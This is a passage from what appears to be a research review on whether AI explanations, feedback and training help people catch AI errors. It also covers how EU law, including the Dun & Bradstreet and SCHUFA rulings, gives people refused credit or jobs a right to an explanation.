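where $p$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $b$ is what she gains by correcting it and $c$ is the effort of checking. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes $c$ smaller. Many earlier experiments used explanations that took as much effort as the task itself, such as a paragraph explaining the answer to a question about a short text. On this theory, it is unsurprising that they made no difference.

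The researchers tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. In most of the experiments, the AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The explanation was a line drawn through the maze to the suggested exit, and the line crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

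The line did not reduce over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but it did in the largest, 50 squares by 50, where accuracy also rose. Solving a maze that size is tedious, but following a line and looking for a crossed wall is fairly easy. Replacing the line with written directions ("left, up, right") removed the benefit, because readers have to trace the directions on the maze themselves. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.

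As expected, participants also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a check that always finds the right exit is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower rate.

Based on their theory, the researchers had also expected a benefit in medium mazes, but they did not find one. Still, Vasconcelos and colleagues randomly assigned people to see explanations or only the suggestion, included wrong advice, and repeated the main result in a second experiment. Their work is convincing evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but it is unclear how many high-stakes decisions resemble the maze task.

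In a maze, the explanation is a proposed solution, and anyone can see whether it works. The bank's attributions add up to the score whether or not the score is right, so a loan officer can't use them to find a mistake in it. Some tools could make checking possible. If the system linked "missed payments" to the credit bureau's record, with the borrower's name and date of birth, she could see within seconds if the payments belonged to someone else with the same name. A doctor can likewise check an AI's report of a fracture if the AI marks the break on the X-ray. But nobody can check in advance whether an applicant will default in three years, however easy the explanation is to read.

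### Language models, sources and contradictions

If what matters is how easily people can check an answer, a link to a source should help more than a fluent argument. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that tested both. In it, 308 people answered factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a language model's answer, and half of these answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details) and whether it included links to sources. The explanations argued for the answer and did not claim to describe how the model had reached it.

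| Shown with the model's answer | Participants correct when the model was right | Participants correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree more with the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Only about a quarter of people clicked on a source when they could, so the benefit might grow if more did. Sources also slowed people down. When the model gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people took 1.39 minutes with sources and 0.89 without.

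These figures also show how an average can mislead. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and people react to it as they did here. They would be correct in 0.9 × 67.2 + 0.1 × 21.8 = 62.7% of cases with the answer alone, 69.2% with sources and 72.1% with an explanation. Explanations would give the highest overall accuracy, although people who had them caught the fewest errors. Readers can't tell this kind of persuasion from better judgement in studies that report only overall accuracy, which include many of those behind the pooled estimates.

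Some explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered "yes" to the question about Brazil and then gave the country's population as about 213 million out of 430 million. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained such a contradiction. This fits the maze results, because readers can see a contradiction without outside knowledge, just as they can see a path crossing a wall. They don't get this warning when a wrong explanation is consistent. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers did not plant them, so something else about those three questions may have contributed.

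### Whether participants could have found the right answer

Hullman, Kale and Hartline argued in 2025 that many experiments on AI-assisted decisions do not give participants enough information to work out the best decision. If so, researchers cannot call a participant's mistake a bias. For example, someone who knows that an AI is right 80% of the time, but can't tell which cases it gets wrong, should follow it every time, even though this means following all of its wrong advice.

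The objection applies to some of the experiments above. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people got wrong without help, and participants who saw no sources had little to go on except the model's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not tell people how accurate the AI was, to limit the influence of trust. But the clinicians in the biased-model study could have resisted more of the bad advice than they did, because they had the symptoms, laboratory results and X-rays and had been right 73% of the time without AI.

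The objection weakens claims about why people fail more than it weakens the comparison between groups. If a researcher randomly assigns people to see an explanation or not, both groups lack the same information, and the difference in their accuracy still measures the explanation's effect in that task. But a null result doesn't show that explanations would fail in a task where they tell people something useful. Some of Haag's studies may have used tasks where they didn't, so 0.09 could understate what a good explanation can do in the right setting.

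Professionals are often in the same position as the participants, though. A loan officer who doesn't know how often scores near 50 are wrong, or what a mistaken refusal costs the bank, can't work out when to override the score. An experiment that withholds this information may therefore be a poor test of human rationality but fairly close to the officer's actual working conditions. In both settings, the remedy is to supply the error rates and costs before asking whether an explanation helps.

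### Why approval is poor evidence

People in these studies usually liked explanations, even when the explanations did not improve their decisions. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment rated how well the model justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. When it gave an explanation without sources, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. An explanation can earn a high rating by being clear, detailed and plausible even if the answer is wrong. The fraud analysts also grew more confident, but they did not reduce their losses.

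The medical imaging studies have the same gap. Of the 22 that asked whether explanations were clinically useful, 20 reported a positive result. Only six explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases the AI had got wrong. Two of those reported a benefit, and both used designs intended to make clinicians question the AI. If a hospital surveyed its doctors, they would probably say the explanations were useful, even if the explanations were hiding the AI's errors.

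### What this means for overrides and user tests

The fourth of the eight recurring recommendations is to give a competent person the power to override the AI. Explanations are less useful for this than Article 14 of the AI Act implies. Clinicians who could override a biased model still lost about 9 points of accuracy, even when explanations exposed the bias. The estimate of −0.35 also indicates that people working with an AI often do worse than the better of the two would have done alone. An organisation may still want a person in charge for accountability, and few of these experiments gave overseers the time and records they would have at work, so the findings do not refute the recommendation. But they do mean that the organisation has to show that its overseers catch errors. The maze and source experiments suggest that overseers would be more likely to do so if they had evidence they could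 check quickly and a reason to check it.

The evidence strengthens the sixth recommendation, to test explanations with their real users. The fraud study reversed an earlier finding with the same analysts and explanation methods, so a test on simplified tasks may give the wrong answer. A useful test would include an AI-only group and wrong advice at a realistic rate, report results separately for right and wrong advice, and weigh mistakes by how serious they are. A placebo explanation is easy to add and shows whether the content of an explanation matters.

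The recommendation is also harder to follow than it sounds. By the standard formula, a researcher needs more than 1,900 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.09, but only about 60 per group for an SMD of 0.52. The larger test would need about half as many people in total as all of Haag's comparisons with AI-only support. No single hospital could run it, and a bank with 30 loan officers would have to randomise cases instead of people, as the fraud study did. The bank's test would still miss a benefit of average size, but it could detect a large benefit or a serious harm, which is what the bank most needs to know before it pays for explanations that slow its officers down.

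## Whether training, feedback and practice change the result

In most experiments on explanations, people work through a few dozen cases with an unfamiliar AI and never find out which of their answers were right. A loan officer who works with one model for years could do better, because she has time to learn when to trust its scores and explanations.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that this omission explains much of the disappointment with human-AI teams. They think explanations help mostly where people "can learn to verify the AI's reliability through feedback". They mean outcome feedback, which tells the user the right answer after each case. An officer who saw whether every borrower repaid might notice that a short job history is a good warning sign for office workers but a poor one for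 seasonal workers. She could then take that attribution seriously for office workers and discount it for seasonal workers.

### The evidence that feedback matters

Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and recorded whether participants had any chance to learn. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 studies gave feedback. The researchers then estimated the average synergy with and without feedback as a standardised mean difference (g). A negative g means that the team did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

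| Studies | Number of results | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explained AI, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explained AI, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

These are credible intervals, meaning that, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true average lies within them. The interval for explained AI without feedback is entirely below zero, so the loss is fairly well established. With feedback, the interval runs from a small loss to a moderate gain, so the evidence for a gain is weak. This interval is wide partly because the 24 results come from just four studies: one on predicting reoffending, one on judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions, one on labelling images,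 and one on classifying leaves.

The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94 and a 97% probability that feedback is associated with higher synergy. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

None of this shows that feedback caused the improvement, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to receive none. The studies that gave feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, they may have used more tasks at which people are about as good as the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams do relatively well on such tasks, so these studies would then report higher synergy even if feedback had no effect. Berger and colleagues checked for this with 12 further analyses that included the other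 characteristics Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the effect held each time. But only four studies gave feedback, which is too few to reliably separate its effect from everything else they have in common.

The re-analysis might also understate what people can learn. Most studies report average performance over the whole session, including the early cases, before participants had learned anything. Berger and colleagues found three datasets that recorded every answer. In these, people learned to side with an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

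### An experiment that varied feedback

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, ran the kind of experiment missing from the re-analysis. They recruited 1,511 people online for two experiments with the same design. Participants estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date, then saw a model's prediction for each couple and could revise their estimate. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no explanation, a bar chart of the factors that influenced the model's predictions overall, or a bar chart of the factors that influenced its prediction for that couple. They also randomized whether participants learned, after each revision, what the couple had chosen.

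To measure trust, they calculated how far each person moved towards the model's prediction, a quantity called the weight of advice:

$$\text{WoA}=\frac{\text{final prediction}-\text{initial prediction}}{\text{AI's prediction}-\text{initial prediction}}$$

If a participant starts at 40%, the model predicts 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. If she goes past the model to 70%, it is 1.5. If she moves away from it to 30%, it is −0.5.

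Feedback raised the weight of advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while neither chart had a reliable effect. Feedback also improved prediction accuracy by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment, but the gain in the second was smaller and could be due to chance.

If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should have helped more when people also had feedback. Ahn and colleagues found no sign of this for either trust or accuracy. The data from the first experiment are consistent with only a small extra benefit from combining feedback with the overall chart, at most about 0.13 standard deviations.

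Feedback raised trust in the model more than it improved accuracy because it also led people to overshoot the model's prediction or move away from it more often. The share of predictions that overshot rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People who had followed the model and found that it did worse than their own first guess trusted it much less on later couples and often went against it.

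This reaction is understandable but usually mistaken. If a well-calibrated model gives couples a 70% chance of a second date, about three in ten will decline. Each refusal looks like an error to someone who followed the model, although the prediction was sound. A loan officer could likewise wrongly conclude from one default that a model is unreliable.

Participants probably can't learn where a model is weak from only ten couples, and nobody's health or income depended on the answers. The experiment also measured people's error rather than synergy. It therefore weakens the case made by Berger and colleagues but doesn't refute it, and a longer experiment on a professional task could still support it.

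### Three kinds of training

An organisation can also teach people about an AI before they use it. The fifth of the eight recommendations is to train users, but it does not specify what they should learn. A bank could teach its officers how AI works in general, how to read the attributions on their screens, or which applicants its model tends to misjudge.

The AI Act's literacy duty covers **general training in AI**, which raises scores on AI literacy tests. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a training exercise scored 55.2 on a literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. They gained most on understanding data. The groups did not differ significantly on the two items about recognising AI persuasion and its influence, although the study was about persuasion.

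AI literacy may do little to protect people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half received a language model's suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and the other half received the same model's suggestions without the errors. The physicians who saw the errors reasoned less accurately. The course did not prevent this harm, but because the trial included no untrained physicians, it can't show whether the course reduced it. The HR managers who rated their own AI literacy highest were not protected from bad advice either.

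**Training in reading explanations** is cheaper and easier to justify. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart specialists and nurses, and six of them at first misread a table of counterfactual explanations. The rows showed three separate ways the patient's predicted risk could have been lower, but these six read them as measurements over time. A doctor who made this mistake on a ward might think her patient was already improving. Several clinicians also did not understand the axis labels on a SHAP chart until the interviewer briefly explained them. Haas and colleagues conclude that clinicians need practical guidance, such as plain-language legends and short tutorials, more than technical detail. One cardiologist suggested using a few worked counterfactuals to introduce new users to the whole system.

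Such a tutorial can prevent misreadings, but an officer who reads the attributions perfectly still can't tell from them whether the score is right.

Training can teach people where a particular AI system fails. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to automate much of this training. A program searches past cases for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too little or too much. A language model describes each group in a sentence, and new users learn these descriptions as rules before they start work. User studies on detecting objects in images and answering questions found that the method can make the human-AI team more accurate. Rieger and colleagues reported in 2025 that explaining an AI's weaknesses also improved human-AI performance in a dynamic control task.

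For a bank, such a rule might read, "Check the credit file yourself if the applicant has a common surname, because the missed payments may belong to someone else." The officer learns when to be suspicious and what to do, which she would not learn from general AI literacy or from knowing how to read a chart.

People who oversee AI seem to want to know its strengths and weaknesses. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, which is under 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches that used an understanding of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had awarded wrongly. The study held only four workshops and reported what participants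 thought of each approach, so it doesn't show which one catches the most errors.

### Whether people learn the task from explanations

An explanation that does not improve the current decision might teach people to make better ones later. A loan officer who reads many good explanations could become a better judge of credit, which would help her when the model is wrong or the system is down.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that people seldom become better decision-makers by using AI explanations because the usual kind lists the reasons for the AI's answer without addressing what the reader was thinking. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the AI chose its answer rather than the one the reader probably had in mind.

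Suppose, for example, that an officer knows the bank's model deducts 20 points for missed payments and 10 for a short job history. She would expect an applicant with both to score 50 and be approved. A contrastive explanation would tell her only what she had overlooked, that the model deducts another 10 points when the two occur together. The usual attributions, −25 and −15, don't show this because they split the extra 10 points between the two factors.

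Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea on 628 people who were asked to choose the best of seven forms of exercise for fictitious characters. A simulated AI recommended one and was right about 71% of the time. A second model, trained on the choices of ordinary people, predicted which exercise a participant would probably pick. The program identified how the recommendation and the predicted choice differed in intensity, goals or the character's preferences, and a language model put the difference into words. Participants did five cases alone, 14 with the help they had been assigned, and then five more alone. The table shows how many of the last five they got right, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

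| Help during the middle 14 cases | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| AI with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| AI with a contrastive explanation | 47% |
| AI with a contrast to a randomly chosen alternative | 41% |
| Contrastive explanation after the participant's own decision | 43% |

People who read contrastive explanations learned significantly more than people who read ordinary ones, and made equally accurate decisions while the AI was helping them. Ordinary explanations were not significantly better than no AI.

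Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, found no learning in a larger experiment with 1,200 people. Participants identified three easily confused species of wild bee in ten photographs without help, then ten with an AI, then ten more without help. Some saw only the AI's answer, with or without its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was either a set of image patches marked as relevant or irrelevant, or the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data. Every group did better with the AI, but adding explanations did not improve performance further, and people were no better than before when they went back to working without it. Showing people similar photographs also made them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it 63% or 69% of the time, depending on how the photographs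 were chosen, compared with 47% for people who saw only its answer.

The results most likely differ because the explanations contained different information. In the exercise study, the explanation stated the rule a person had probably missed. In the bee study, participants had to work out for themselves what distinguished the species, such as a fuzzy orange abdomen instead of a shiny brown one. The Social Security experiment is consistent with this interpretation, since people who practised with real reasons later did better than people who practised with empty ones. But the studies also differed in task, pay and length, which may have contributed to the different results.

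Both experiments tested people immediately afterwards, so they do not show whether the learning lasts for weeks. Neither involved professionals, who have fewer obvious gaps in their knowledge for an explanation to fill. Explanations that teach well also carry a risk, because if a model relies on a false pattern, people would learn that too.

### How practice can mislead

People who practice with an AI learn about the cases they happen to see. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with unexplained suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct on the first ten mammograms, because the researchers wanted the system to seem credible, and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

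| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, points out that the table compares wrong advice with correct advice, so it doesn't show how many mammograms the radiologists would have read correctly without AI. Every radiologist also saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so there is no way to tell how much of the fall in accuracy those suggestions caused. The AI's error rate, 12 in 40, is far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings.

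Even so, the design shows how little a short run of good results proves. If an AI is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, the chance that it gets ten in a row right is

$$(1-e)^{10}$$

Hospital staff who practice on ten randomly chosen cases have a 35% chance of seeing no errors from an AI that is wrong one time in ten, and about a 6% chance if it is wrong one time in four. A vendor who picks the cases can leave out the errors altogether. Practice should therefore include errors of the kind the system really makes.

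The very experienced radiologists resisted bad advice best, and a smaller study of brain scans had a similar result. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The share did not change for very experienced readers.

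This is experience of the job rather than of the AI, and a training course can't supply it quickly. It may also lead experts to reject the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on judgments about tutoring. On 21% of questions, the tutors were wrong although the AI was right, compared with 13% for the others.

### Where feedback comes late or never

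Credit, hiring and much of medicine lack the prompt, accurate feedback that the proposal by Berger and colleagues depends on. They acknowledge that late or noisy feedback hinders learning.

In lending, the feedback is also one-sided. Suppose an officer follows the model on 100 applications with scores near 50, approving 60 and refusing 40. Six of the 60 borrowers default, and 25 of the 40 refused applicants would have repaid. After two or three years she learns about the six defaults but never about the 25 applicants she wrongly refused, so the only mistakes she can see are bad loans. If she learns from this feedback, she will become stricter with applicants whom the model already treats too harshly.

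Employers have the same problem, since they never see how a rejected candidate would have done the job. They do see how the people they hired perform, but a manager's appraisal may come a year later and depends on the manager and the team as well as the recruit.

Doctors sometimes get good feedback. A biopsy can show within days whether a suspicious shadow is cancer, but a cancer that the radiologist missed may appear years later at another hospital. Treatment can also make feedback unclear. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and the patient recovers after staff step in, nobody knows whether the prediction was right.

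Even frequent feedback may not show users that a model is bad. Hospitals across the United States used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors using it saw one alert at a time and got no alert for the cases it missed.

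Delayed feedback also makes it harder to tell which person or system was at fault. A loan that fails after three years may have passed through a scoring model, a fraud check and two officers. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) reports biased blame in a game with several AI advisers.

### Audited past cases and planted errors

Organisations can create some of the feedback that the work itself does not provide. A bank could take loans from three years ago, hide the outcomes, ask its officers to decide each one again with the score and attributions, and then reveal who repaid. Officers would learn in an afternoon how decisions turned out over three years, including for the kinds of applicant for whom the score is unreliable. The exercise would still leave out applicants the bank refused, unless it had lent to a random sample of them as a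 trial.

Revealing the results is more useful if people discuss why the AI went wrong. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) adapted the after-action review, a structured debriefing best known from the US Army, to help people assess an AI. A bank could use a similar review to examine a quarter's least accurate scores.

Planted test cases work even where the outcome will never be known, because the organisation knows about the error in advance. The bank could add a file that includes missed payments by someone else with the same name and see whether the officer notices. It would have to remove the file before it led to a real decision.

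Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians real children's records, including some chosen because the researchers' software suggested the wrong diagnosis. Trainees got none of those cases right, while clinicians who had finished their medical training got 67% right. Both groups were about as confident when the software was wrong as when it was right. These percentages rest on about ten decisions, so the exact figures are unreliable. Leroy and colleagues recommend AI-literacy training as a remedy but did not test it.

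A bank planning such tests would face the same sample-size problem. If one officer catches five of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, which is too wide a range to judge her by. If 30 officers each see ten planted errors and catch half between them, the plausible range for the department is roughly 44% to 56%. Planted errors are therefore better for judging the arrangement than for ranking staff.

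The bank must also choose carefully which errors to plant and how often. Officers may learn to distrust good scores if planted errors are far more common than the model's own, and they will learn to catch only crude errors if the bank plants no other kind.

### Deciding before seeing the AI

Another way to protect an officer's judgment is to have her read the file and record a decision before the software shows her the score. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. According to Buçinca and colleagues, in earlier experiments it significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and explanation from the start, but people disliked it.

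Their own results were less encouraging. People who saw the contrastive explanation only after deciding learned no more than people who saw it before (43% versus 47%), and their decisions were no more accurate. They also felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI.

Choosing an answer before seeing a recommendation seems to help people resist wrong advice under time pressure. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants worked through medical emergencies against a countdown. Of 58 answers that people had already chosen when a wrong recommendation appeared, they changed only two to a wrong answer. In another 31 of the 102 cases with a wrong recommendation, people answered and moved on before it appeared, so they avoided the bad advice but would also have missed good advice.

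People who make their own decision first are still drawn to the AI's answer when they have time to revise. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate, saw the AI's and then moved about halfway towards it (a weight of advice of 0.51). The pull was stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the expert and the AI are about equally accurate, since averaging two independent estimates usually reduces the error. It is harmful when the AI is badly wrong and the expert was nearly right.

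People may also revise a judgment because they trust the AI, without re-examining the case much. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that when radiology residents changed their classification of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output, they sometimes did so because the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

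The most dependable benefit of having people decide before they see the AI's output may be the record it leaves. A hospital that stores the first judgment, the AI's output and the final decision can later work out how often the AI led doctors to correct a mistake and how often it led them to make one. It can't separate these effects if doctors see the AI's output from the start. Deciding first takes extra time on every case, including the many easy ones where the person and the model would have agreed anyway. A bank could reduce that time by asking for a first decision only on scores near the threshold and on a random sample of the rest.

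### What familiarity does over time

Clinicians tend to expect experience with a system to solve the problem. Five of the 15 people in the study by Haas and colleagues stressed that trust in such a system grows slowly through continuous use, and that explanations can support this process but not replace it. The Australian intensive-care staff also expected to need explanations less as they got used to a tool.

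These expectations are plausible for trust, but trust can grow without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. The radiologists in the mammography experiment probably trusted the system more after ten correct suggestions, just before it began to mislead them. Hospitals used the sepsis model routinely without noticing how often it failed.

Long use of AI may also weaken the skills needed to oversee it. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, the rate in procedures done without AI was 22.4%. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the patients may have differed between the two periods,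 so the fall may have other causes. If AI use did cause it, doctors may be getting worse at catching the AI's errors as they grow more comfortable with the system.

### How far this supports recommendations 3, 5 and 8

The third recommendation is to state the system's limits and error rates. Studies that Ahn and colleagues review found that both stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust more than the model's stated confidence in each answer did. But a change in trust does not necessarily lead to better decisions. The experiments on onboarding and on explaining weaknesses support a more specific version of the recommendation, in which the provider says which cases the system fails on and what the user should do then. The evidence comes from a handful of tasks, none of them lending or hiring. Article 13 already requires the instructions to describe circumstances that could lower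 accuracy, so providers could add such rules with little extra work.

The evidence for the fifth recommendation, to train users, varies by type of training. General AI literacy has the weakest evidence of protecting users against wrong advice, although it is the kind of training the law mentions most broadly. A short lesson in reading an explanation is worth giving because it takes minutes and prevents plain misreadings, but nobody has shown that it leads to better decisions. Training in a system's own failures has the best evidence, and practice on cases that include those failures is a reasonable way to deliver it. A hospital that can offer only one course should teach users how its system fails.

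The sepsis model provides the strongest argument for the eighth recommendation, to monitor use and revise. An audit of the records found failures that individual users could not have discovered, however well they were trained. The Polish study suggests that hospitals should monitor their staff as well as the software. Sánchez proposes auditing how well clinicians perform without AI and tracking how often they disagree with it or override it, but presents these as ideas that still need testing. There is good evidence that problems go unnoticed without monitoring, but much less on which kind of monitoring catches them in time.

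## Explanations for people affected by a decision

Loan officers can get training, feedback and a credit file to check, but a refused applicant usually gets only a letter. The applicant who scored 40 never sees the model and has no past cases to compare with her own, but she knows better than anyone at the bank whether the missed payments are hers. What she can ask for depends on where she lives and how large a part the software played in the decision.

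### CK's phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court papers as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people find out how organisations use their data.

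Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling CK any more. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had infringed the GDPR. The company sent CK nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

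CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose the personal data it had used, its formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court whether the law required this much disclosure.

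In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The ruling came more than five years after she had won her first case. The GDPR lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for a human to step in, and the court reasoned that people can't use these rights properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand and in plain language, and it must show which of her data the company used. A company can't avoid this duty by pointing out that its model is complicated.

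A company can't meet the duty by handing over its algorithm either. The judges ruled out both a complex formula and a description of every step, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. If the bank's model combined a thousand decision trees, for example, a printout of all of them wouldn't help the applicant understand the decision.

More usefully, the judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation. *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, Langenbucher's paper on credit scoring, also argues that counterfactuals might fit the ruling. But the judges offered this as one possibility, so a national court could still ask for more.

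The words "actually applied" also require a company to describe its real procedure, which Article 13 of the AI Act does not explicitly demand. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable score it had sent CK.

CK still can't easily check whether the explanation is true. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be useless if companies could send false information. The Court of Justice confirmed that people may see the personal data a company holds and check that it is correct. But it did not adopt the expert's list, which would also have let CK check the calculation.

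### Trade secrets

A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this.

An article on the *Dun & Bradstreet* case calls the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" because it excludes in-depth technical information and adds a burdensome procedure. The exclusion matters, because an expert acting for CK could have searched a year of other people's scores for someone with similar data and a different result. But few people would hire an expert over a €10 phone contract, and most would learn more from a plain explanation than from a formula. The ruling probably hurts consumer groups and researchers most, because they could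 use the technical detail but lack the investigative powers of a data protection authority.

### Which decisions the law covers

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. A lender might therefore try to avoid the right by having someone sign each refusal.

The Court made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that the agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. CK could therefore direct the claim at Dun & Bradstreet, the company that knew how the score was produced.

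Otherwise, the lender owes reasons that only the agency could give. As recently as November 2026, Piernot argued in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence it needs.

The SCHUFA ruling less clearly helps the applicant who scored 40, because the bank uses its own model and a loan officer makes the decision. If the officer really examines each file, the decision is not solely automated and the GDPR right may not apply. But an officer can review every file and still miss most errors, as the Italian clinicians did.

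The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive avoids this difficulty because its Article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Applicants can ask for human intervention, an explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their view, and a review of the decision. The explanation must be clear and set out the "logic" of the processing, its risks and how it influenced the result. National governments had until November 2025 to write these rights into national law, and lenders have had to respect them since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

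The directive doesn't define "logic". Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that a lender could take the word to mean anything from a statement that AI was used to a full set of formulas. Courts have also differed over similar words in the GDPR. An Amsterdam appeal court required only the general weight of each factor across all cases, while an adviser to the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case thought people should also get the reasons for their own result. The ruling in CK's case supports the adviser's view, and national courts will probably interpret the directive in light of that ruling.

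People refused a job or a public benefit may be entitled to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. The article covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so the right still applies when a manager signs off on the decision. A person who considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could contain fairly little detail. An employer might reply that software ranked 300 applications by qualifications and experience, and that the company interviewed the top 20.

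Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right.

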